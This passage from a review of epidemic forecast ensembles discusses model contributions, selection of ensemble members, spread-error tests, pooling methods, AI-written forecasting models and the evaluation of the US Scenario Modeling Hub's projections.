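This is closer to zero than a whenever e lies between a and −(2n − 1)a. If eight models are on average 20 deaths too low, a ninth improves the mean if its own error is anywhere between 20 too low and 340 too high. A ninth forecast that is 160 too high therefore makes the mean exactly right, while one that is 25 too low makes the mean worse, even though it is much more accurate than the first.

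Something similar happened in Massachusetts, where nine models forecast COVID-19 deaths four weeks ahead for the week ending 25 December 2021. Most forecasts were somewhat too low. The forecast from CovidAnalytics-DELPHI was much too high and had a WIS of 123.4, compared with 20.4 for Karlen-pypm, one of the more accurate models. DELPHI was the least accurate of the nine that week, but it was also the most important to the ensemble because it was the only one whose error offset the others'.

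A single week like this can mislead, because a model that always forecasts far too many deaths will improve the ensemble when the other models are too low and worsen it when they are right. Over longer periods, Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models generally contributed more to the ensemble. They examined ten models of US deaths over 109 weeks, from November 2020 to November 2022, and combined them with an equally weighted mean. The table gives six of the ten.

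| Model | Average WIS (lower is better) | Importance, with missing forecasts given the worst score | Importance, with missing forecasts left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPagano-RtDriven | 40.2 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Karlen-pypm | 41.2 | 0.92 | 1.54 |
| MOBS-GLEAM_COVID | 45.8 | −0.21 | 0.10 |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 51.7 | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| UCSD_NEU-DeepGLEAM | 52.6 | −0.70 | −0.46 |
| PSI-DRAFT | 71.7 | −1.00 | −0.31 |

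MOBS-GLEAM was the fourth most accurate of the ten models, but it added less to the ensemble than the USC model, which came seventh. It added less under either treatment of missing forecasts, although the sign of MOBS-GLEAM's contribution depends on the treatment. This is probably because the pool also contained DeepGLEAM, which combines the GLEAM simulation with deep learning. A study of model types would probably label the two differently, even though one is partly built from the other.

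These values depend on the rest of the pool. Kim and colleagues also calculated each model's average contribution across all the possible smaller ensembles, using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among members of a group. All the models except the least accurate, PSI-DRAFT, scored higher on this measure. MOBS-GLEAM rose from −0.21 to 1.06 when missing forecasts were given the worst score, because adding it helped small ensembles but not the ensemble of the nine other models. A hub that ranks models only by their own accuracy misses this difference. Software such as *modelimportance* (2026) now makes it easier for organisers to calculate contributions alongside the usual scores.

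### Choosing models by their record

Becker and colleagues found that dropping the weaker models from a hub's ensemble mostly left it about as good, averaged over the five countries. They chose the 3, 5, 8 or 10 models with the best scores over the previous four weeks, and either weighted them equally or gave the best ones more weight. For deaths, these smaller ensembles did worse than the full one more often than they did better. The clearest gains were for cases in Poland, which the researchers think may be due to chance.

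Some small ensembles beat the full one over the whole year, but nobody could have identified them in advance with this method. A model's accuracy over four weeks may reflect the phase of the epidemic more than the model's quality.

Fox and colleagues built better ensembles by ranking whole groups of models instead of individual models. Choosing the models with the best individual records beat random ensembles of the same size 63% of the time. Choosing the group that had performed best as an ensemble raised this to 87.9%. A group's record includes the effect of errors that offset one another, while individual scores don't, so the improvement is indirect evidence that independence matters.

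The two studies agree more than these results suggest, because they used different baselines. Becker and colleagues compared their selected models with an ensemble of all available models, while the percentages from Fox and colleagues are relative to random groups of the same size. In the US data, the best groups of four models performed about as well as the hub's published ensemble, and adding more models to them often made their forecasts worse. Choosing models well therefore let a hub use fewer of them, but didn't make its forecasts much more accurate.

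Changing which models are selected as the epidemic moves from one phase to another might work better. This worked on the simulated outbreaks in *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data*, but as described earlier, the adaptive ensemble's central forecasts were poor on real COVID-19 data.

### Forecasting models written by an AI system

Automated modelling could supply hubs with many more models, and perhaps more varied ones. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes ERA, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. The system keeps earlier versions so that it can return to one if later changes stop helping. For COVID-19 hospital admissions in the 2024–25 season, ERA chose a model for each forecasting period by its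 performance over the preceding six weeks. Its forecasts had an average WIS of 26, compared with 29 for the US hub's ensemble.

The researchers ran this test after the season had ended, and *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* (Bracher and Funk, 2026) shows that almost all of the advantage came from better data. The hub's teams had worked with provisional counts, many of which health agencies later revised, while ERA's model used the revised counts. The two sets of forecasts were equally accurate where the latest count had changed by at most 1%, but ERA's error was 31% lower where it had changed by more than 25%. Nine of the 1,430 combinations of state and week accounted for a fifth of the total difference.

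Leaked data of this kind can make a new model's errors look more independent as well as smaller. A wrong provisional count shifts most of the hub's forecasts in the same direction, but a model that uses the corrected count doesn't share that error. Its errors would therefore be less correlated with those of the other models in such a test, but this difference would disappear in real-time forecasting.

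ERA has since done well in a fair test. In the 2025–26 season, Google submitted forecasts to the hubs before the outcomes were known, using an ensemble of models that ERA had written. Martinson, Brenner and colleagues (2026) report in *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* that this ensemble consistently matched or beat the hub ensembles for influenza, COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus. Bracher and Funk note that it came first for all three diseases.

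An ensemble's error can fall without its models' errors becoming more independent. For a large ensemble of unbiased models, the typical error is roughly s√c, where s is a typical model's error and c is the correlation between the models' errors. A 10% improvement could come from each model being 10% more accurate, or equally from the error correlation falling from 0.60 to 0.49 with no change in the models' accuracy. The ensemble's score is the same in both cases, but agreement among the models would be better evidence of accuracy in the second.

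Models written by ERA may resemble one another. In the retrospective 2024–25 study, Aygün and colleagues also had ERA write models from descriptions of existing ones, from combinations of two existing models, and from ideas that other AI tools had proposed. Fourteen of these models beat the hub's ensemble over a three-week test period. Ten were hybrids of two models, and one was a reimplementation of a model already in the hub. The two models used most often in the successful hybrids were a simple seasonal average and an autoregressive model from the University of Massachusetts. Hybrids built from the same model are likely to share some of its mistakes.

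Aygün and colleagues compared the 14 strategies and the other generated programs by the similarity of their code, and found clusters there too. Martinson and colleagues describe the later system's models as methodologically diverse, and they used an automated judge to check that the programs followed their intended theories. Checking the programs is better than relying on labels, but the European results show that different methods don't guarantee different errors. Correlating the real-time errors of the AI-written models with one another, and with those of the hub's other models, would show directly how similar their errors are.

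A search system could also optimize for independence from the start. Dudley and Eisenberg suggest training models with a penalty for errors that correlate with the existing ensemble's, instead of rewarding only individual accuracy. ERA can optimize any goal that can be expressed as a score, so researchers could use it to search for the model that would most improve a hub's ensemble, though that model might rank well down the leaderboard.

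## Studies that test whether agreement itself carries information

To test whether forecasts tend to be more accurate when models agree closely, analysts have to compare forecast errors from times when the models were close together with errors from times when they were far apart. Weather forecasters have long done this, and researchers have tried something similar in a few epidemic studies.

### How weather forecasters test the spread

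Weather centres usually build an ensemble by running one model many times from slightly different starting conditions. To test it, they sort a large number of past forecasts by spread, divide them into groups, and compare the spread in each group with the typical error of the ensemble's mean. If the groups with less spread had smaller errors, the spread contains information about accuracy. Grouping is necessary because the error of a single forecast is partly luck, and the mean of a widely scattered ensemble is sometimes close to the outcome.

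The test has two parts, and an ensemble can pass one and fail the other. Here are two invented ensembles, each with as many tight weeks as wide ones:

| | Spread, tight weeks | Typical error, tight weeks | Spread, wide weeks | Typical error, wide weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble A | 50 | 100 | 150 | 300 |
| Ensemble B | 50 | 112 | 150 | 112 |

Ensemble A's spread is only half its error, but a forecaster who knows this can double the spread to estimate the error. Over all the weeks together, Ensemble B's spread and error both have a root-mean-square of 112. But its errors are just as large when the models agree as when they disagree, so agreement is no reason for extra confidence.

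A shared bias can also distort the result. According to *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* (2025), the usual reading of the test holds only if bias contributes very little to the error. If forecasts are 60 too low on average and also have a random error of 80, their typical error is 100. A spread of 100 would then look right even though the forecasts are consistently too low.

The same paper's correction for errors in the observations assumes that those errors are unrelated to the forecasts. This assumption is doubtful for epidemics, because the faulty counts that analysts use to score a forecast often come from the same system that supplied the models' data.

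### Why an ensemble of opportunity may fail

The starting conditions in a weather ensemble are meant to be a fair sample of the states the atmosphere could be in, given the measurements. If they are, and the model is good, the real weather behaves like one more run of the model. The expected squared error of the mean of n runs is then (1 + 1/n) times the variance of the runs, so with 20 runs the typical error is about 2% larger than their standard deviation, or spread. When the atmosphere is hard to predict, small differences at the start grow quickly, and the spread and the error rise together. The runs in real weather ensembles often differ too little, but designers can change how they vary the runs and test again.

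In the earlier formulas for correlated errors, this ideal case corresponds to an error correlation of exactly 0.5. Nothing keeps the correlation at that level when teams submit whatever models they have. Dudley and Eisenberg found an average correlation of 0.60, at which the mean of 28 unbiased models would have a typical error about 1.24 times their spread.

A constant mismatch of this kind would be easy to correct, but the correlation can change from week to week. If a testing backlog makes every model forecast too low, the forecasts may move closer together while their error grows. The group of forecasts with the closest agreement will then include some of the worst ones.

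### Influenza ensembles built from one model

Several epidemic studies have tested this on ensembles similar to those used in weather forecasting, with many simulations from a single transmission model. *Week 51 Influenza Forecast for the 2012-2013 U.S. Season* (2012) used retrospective forecasts for US cities over seven influenza seasons. Forecasts tended to be more accurate when the predicted peak dates were less spread out, and the study used this relationship to attach a confidence level to its live forecasts. But at every lead time, accuracy stopped improving once the spread fell below a certain level.

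*Retrospective Parameter Estimation and Forecast of Respiratory Syncytial Virus* sorted RSV forecasts into ten groups by variance. Forecasts with lower variance were generally more accurate about the outbreak's start, the date and height of its peak, and the share of people infected. *Counteracting structural errors in ensemble forecast of influenza outbreaks* found that the spread in predicted peak dates also helped indicate how accurate forecasts of the peak's height would be, especially when the peak was only a few weeks away.

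Forecasters can use these results to state how likely a new forecast is to be right, which *Forecasting Influenza Epidemics in Hong Kong* compares to a weather service giving a chance of rain. If forecasts with a given spread put the peak in the right week 70% of the time in past seasons, the next forecast with that spread is given 70% confidence. Shaman and Kandula (2015) improved on this in *Improved Discrimination of Influenza Forecast Accuracy Using Consecutive Predictions* by also counting how many weeks in a row the system had made the same prediction.

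Researchers can also deliberately choose how the simulations in an ensemble differ. Pei, Cane and Shaman (2019), in *Predictability in process-based ensemble forecast of influenza*, used a method from weather forecasting to calculate which small errors in an influenza model's starting conditions would grow fastest. They then varied the simulations in those directions, which improved forecasts one to four weeks ahead in retrospective tests on 95 US cities.

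These studies are good evidence that agreement can be informative, but they tested agreement among runs that share the same equations. The spread among those runs reflects uncertainty about the starting conditions and parameters, but not errors in the equations, which affect every run. The record of past forecasts makes up for some of this because it shows how accurate forecasts were when the runs agreed closely, whatever the reason, but a new disease has no such record.

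### Tests with separate models

*Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data* comes closest to the weather test with models of different structure. As described earlier, the correlation between the models' spread and the median ensemble's error, both measured as percentages, was 0.51 in its simulated outbreaks. The researchers calculated that even an unbiased ensemble could have reached only about 0.6, so 0.51 is a strong result.

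The error was small when the 14 models agreed closely, but ranged from small to very large when they disagreed.

Close agreement might not be as reliable in a real epidemic. The simulated hospital data had no delays or misreporting, which are one of the main reasons real models agree on a wrong number. The researchers say the relationship between agreement and accuracy needs more validation before anyone uses it to assign confidence to forecasts.

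The best evidence from real forecasts by separate teams concerns the direction of the epidemic. In *Shape-based Evaluation of Epidemic Forecasts*, Srivastava, Singh and Lee (2022) took forecasts of weekly cases and deaths from the US COVID-19 hub and described each four-week curve by how closely it resembled each of six basic shapes, including a surge, a steady decrease and a flat line. Agreement between two forecasts is 1 if their descriptions are the same and −1 if they are opposite. They scored each forecast by comparing it with the actual curve in the same way.

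Models often agreed on the shape even when their numbers differed. Scores were generally better when agreement was higher, most clearly for an ensemble that averaged the models' shapes instead of their numbers. For cases, agreement was above 0.25 in about 60% of states and weeks, and the shape ensemble's worst score there was close to 0.25. The hub's ensemble, which combined the numbers, had a worst score of about −1 in the same group, so at least once it predicted almost exactly the wrong shape even though the models agreed moderately well.

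Srivastava and colleagues present the rise in the worst score as evidence that agreement indicates reliability. Part of this rise is automatic, because raising the threshold removes forecasts, and the worst of those that remain can't be worse than the worst of the full set. But removing 40% of the forecasts at random would probably have left some very bad ones in, so the shape ensemble's result still suggests that agreement was informative.

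In California, agreement about deaths also seemed to fall when the trend was changing, which is when a warning would be useful. This suggests that the models didn't all miss turning points in the same way.

However, the shape scores mostly ignore size. Suppose weekly cases are 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000, and the forecast was 1,000, 1,200, 1,600 and 2,400. The forecast is 70% too low in the fourth week. But both curves have the shape of a surge, so it scores almost perfectly unless its rise is small enough to count as nearly flat. A hospital could therefore have good reason to trust a surge that the models agree on and still prepare far too few beds.

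### How hub archives could settle the question

No published study seems to have run the full spread–error test on the size of real hub forecasts across many seasons. The hubs' archives contain what it needs. *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse* describes shared software for hub data, evaluation and ensembles, which would make it easier to repeat the test for several diseases. An analyst could proceed as follows:

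1. Take the logarithm of each model's median forecast for the same place, week and horizon, and calculate the spread. Without logarithms, large epidemics would have both larger spreads and larger errors, and the test would find a relationship that came only from size.
2. Sort the forecasts into ten groups by spread, separately for each horizon, and compare the ensemble's errors between groups.
3. Repeat this for periods of growth, peaks and decline, and check whether the errors in the tight groups have the same sign.
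4. Check whether the spread predicts the error any better than the recent growth rate or the width of the models' own intervals does.
5. Choose the rule using some waves or seasons and test it on later ones.

The fourth step matters because forecasts usually scatter more when an epidemic is moving fast, which is already visible in the case counts. If the scatter adds no information beyond those counts, agreement isn't worth measuring separately. The small number of independent waves is the main limit on the fifth step, so influenza, which has a new season each year, would be a better place to start than COVID-19.

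### What happens to disagreement when forecasts are pooled

An analyst would need the individual forecasts for this test, because averaging their quantiles ignores how far apart the forecasts are. Suppose one model's 80% interval for hospital admissions is 90 to 110 and another's is 190 to 210. Averaging their quantiles gives 140 to 160. A linear pool instead mixes the two distributions with equal weight. If both are normal, the pool's 80% interval is about 93 to 207.

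The means are the same, 150, but the variances are very different. As *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* sets out for the linear pool,

variance of the pool = average variance of the models + variance of the models' means

In this example the first term is about 61 and the second is 2,500, so disagreement accounts for 98% of the pool's variance. With quantile averaging, the variance stays at about 61. The pool gives the range from 140 to 160 almost no probability, but a reader who sees only the two ends of its wide interval cannot tell.

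Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, argue that the choice between a linear pool and quantile averaging should depend on why the models disagree. If the models represent competing hypotheses, one of which may be right, the linear pool is more suitable because it keeps each possibility. If they are noisy estimates of the same distribution, quantile averaging is better because the noise cancels.

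They illustrated this with simulated outbreaks in a population of 1,000. Four models assumed different transmission rates, and in one version two also assumed that immunity fades and two that it lasts. A year's total was usually between 500 and 1,000 cases without fading immunity, but many outbreaks reached 1,500 to 2,000 with it. The quantile-averaged forecast had one of its peaks between 1,000 and 1,500 cases, where few outcomes fell, and the linear pool scored better for 84% of simulated outcomes.

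Fading immunity hardly affected the height of the first peak, and for that outcome the models differed mainly in their transmission rates. Quantile averaging scored better for 54% of outcomes, and for 71% when the true transmission rate was the average of the models' rates.

The simulated truth always lay within the range of assumptions the researchers had considered, which favours any method that represents those assumptions well. In another version, where every model assumed lasting immunity, the two methods gave similar distributions because the linear pool had little disagreement to preserve. If immunity had faded in a real outbreak, both distributions would have been too narrow.

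Many forecast hubs take the median of the models' quantiles. *Combining models to generate consensus medium-term projections* explains that England's COVID-19 projections instead used an equal mixture, so a "consensus" projection could be wide because the models disagreed. In Europe, Sherratt, Srivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Characterising information gains and losses when collecting multiple epidemic model outputs*, compared methods using 5,920 simulated epidemic curves from five teams. A linear pool represented the long upper tail of possible outcomes well, but the median of the models' quantiles did not, so a planner who saw only the median would have had less warning of a very large wave.

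### Agreement on order and agreement on size

Many decisions depend less on the exact number of admissions than on which option leads to fewer. In *When do we need multiple infectious disease models?*, Wade-Malone, Howerton and colleagues (2024) asked whether models agree more often on how options rank than on the size of outcomes. They began with 2,091 versions of the SIR model, whose R0 ranged from 1.5 to 12.5. Each version projected infections over 50 days in a population of 1,000 under two options, either cutting transmission by 30%, for instance through masks, or vaccinating about 1% of susceptible people a day.

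The versions often differed on which option was better. With a transmission rate of 1 and a recovery rate of 0.2, the model projected 919 infections with vaccination and 961 with masks. With rates of 1.15 and 0.4, it projected 847 with vaccination and 797 with masks.

The researchers then drew random sets of six models. In 68% of the sets, at least four models ranked the same option first. At least four agreed on the size of the uncontrolled outbreak to within 20 infections in 18% of the sets, and to within 50 infections in half of them.

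The 68% agreement on order is what one would expect if each model had chosen at random, because six coin tosses will produce at least four heads or at least four tails 69% of the time. The comparison therefore gives little reason to favour order over size. Agreement on order was well above chance only among models with similar transmission and recovery rates, which also agreed more on size.

In this framework, disagreement over order is less worrying because it was most common where the choice of option had the least effect. Among models with an R0 between 3 and 4, 45% of pairs preferred different options, but for those models the choice made a difference of at most 44 infections, compared with up to 250 across all the models.

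#### Fourteen rounds of real projections

The same researchers also examined the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which collects projections several months ahead from separate teams. In each of 14 public rounds, between four and nine models projected hospital admissions under four scenarios, for the country and 51 other locations, giving 728 sets of projections. The table shows how often the models gave a scenario the same rank.

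| Scenario | More than half of the models agreed | At least three-quarters agreed |
|---|---|---|
| A, usually the most optimistic | 97% | 70% |
| B, intermediate | 91% | 37% |
| C, intermediate | 93% | 33% |
| D, usually the most pessimistic | 97% | 70% |

Whether the models agreed more on rank than on size depends on how close two numbers must be to count as agreeing. For scenario B, at least as many models agreed on size as on rank in 52% of sets when the allowed difference was 200 admissions per 100,000 people, and in 98% when it was 1,000. But 1,000 per 100,000 is 1% of the population, which is too wide a margin for planning hospital beds.

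Wade-Malone and colleagues compared the real sets of projections with artificial sets, drawing each artificial number at random from the range of the models' projections for that scenario. In 77% of the real sets, agreement on the order was higher than in 90% of the artificial sets. Agreement on size was generally lower than in the artificial sets.

Models can agree on the ranking of scenarios but disagree on the totals when some models are consistently high and others consistently low. If one model projects 100, 150, 200 and 250 admissions for the four scenarios and another projects 1,000, 1,500, 2,000 and 2,500, their rankings are identical but their totals differ tenfold. An error that raises or lowers all of a model's projections together can leave its ranking intact, which is a good reason to trust rankings more than totals.

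### How the Scenario Modeling Hub's projections turned out

A ranking of scenarios can't be checked directly, since at most one of them takes place. In *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023) instead checked whether the values in the hub's nearly 1.8 million projections were the right size. New variants that the scenarios hadn't anticipated invalidated their assumptions after 22 weeks on average. The researchers excluded the weeks after that point and scored the scenarios that had been closest to what happened.

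The hub combined its models with a trimmed linear pool, which leaves out the highest and lowest probabilities at each value before averaging. While the assumptions held, this ensemble ranked first in 19 of 42 combinations of round and outcome, more often than any single model, and in the top three in 39. Its WIS was 39% to 58% better than a no-change forecast's. It also did better than an ensemble based on the median of the models' quantiles, so it was useful to keep the disagreement between the models.

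Combining the models into an ensemble offset some of their individual overconfidence. For hospital admissions, the typical model's 95% intervals contained only 42% of outcomes, while the ensemble's contained 80%. The paper's abstract describes coverage as near the target, which overstates it, because the ensemble's intervals missed four times as often as they should have.

The ensemble was also weak at anticipating increases. It identified the trend correctly in 43% of the weeks scored, compared with 33% for random guessing. But it caught only 24% of increases, so a surge was still possible when the projections showed none.

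Some of the rounds hint at whether agreement is informative. In Round 13, in spring 2022, the models disagreed substantially, partly because they were sensitive to small differences in how immunity faded, and this disagreement correctly signalled that the ensemble might do poorly. But the ensemble did worst in the two rounds before the Delta wave, even though their scenarios had covered Delta's actual transmissibility. Howerton and colleagues suggest that likely causes include vaccine protection fading unexpectedly fast and people changing their behaviour. A linear pool widens its interval when models disagree, so if none of the models allows for such a change, the interval won't widen to reflect it.

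A scenario can match the outcome closely and still be wrong. A model with too much transmission, for example, can give the right total under a scenario with too much vaccination. In 18 of the 42 combinations, the scenarios that the researchers had judged most plausible didn't have the best scores.

### Rankings that the scenarios build in

Modellers may often agree on a ranking of scenarios because they were told to assume it. The scenarios in *Scenario Projections of Respiratory Syncytial Virus Hospitalizations Averted Due to New Immunizations* specified how well each product works, such as an average effectiveness of 75% for the vaccine for older adults. They also set the share of infants protected, at 40% in the pessimistic scenarios and 80% in the optimistic ones. Any model that follows these instructions should project fewer infant admissions in the optimistic scenarios, so five models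 that agree on this provide no more evidence that the products work than one model does.

Wade-Malone and colleagues accept that shared expectations probably explain some of the agreement in the COVID-19 hub. The early rounds mostly compared faster and slower vaccination or stronger and weaker restrictions, and in 86% of locations the models agreed on order more than nine-tenths of the artificial sets did. In the last four rounds, which dealt with boosters, fading immunity and new variants, the order was less obvious and the share of locations fell to 76%. That is still far more than the 10% one would expect if the real projections had been like the artificial ones.

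That is a partial answer, because the hub still specified many of the assumptions in the later rounds. The SIR experiment gives a better one. All 2,091 models assumed the same effects for masks and vaccination, yet masks came out better in about half of them and vaccination in the other half. Models that share assumptions about how well each intervention works can therefore still differ on which kind is better, because that also depends on how fast the disease spreads and how long people stay infectious.

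The objection is strongest when the scenarios differ only in how much of the same intervention they include, such as vaccination. Models can still help estimate how many admissions the extra vaccination would prevent. When the scenarios compare different interventions, agreement on their ranking is more informative, provided that the models differ in the features that could reverse it. The ranking still depends on the assumed effects, so if a vaccine protects half as well as every team was told to assume, all the models may rank the wrong option first.
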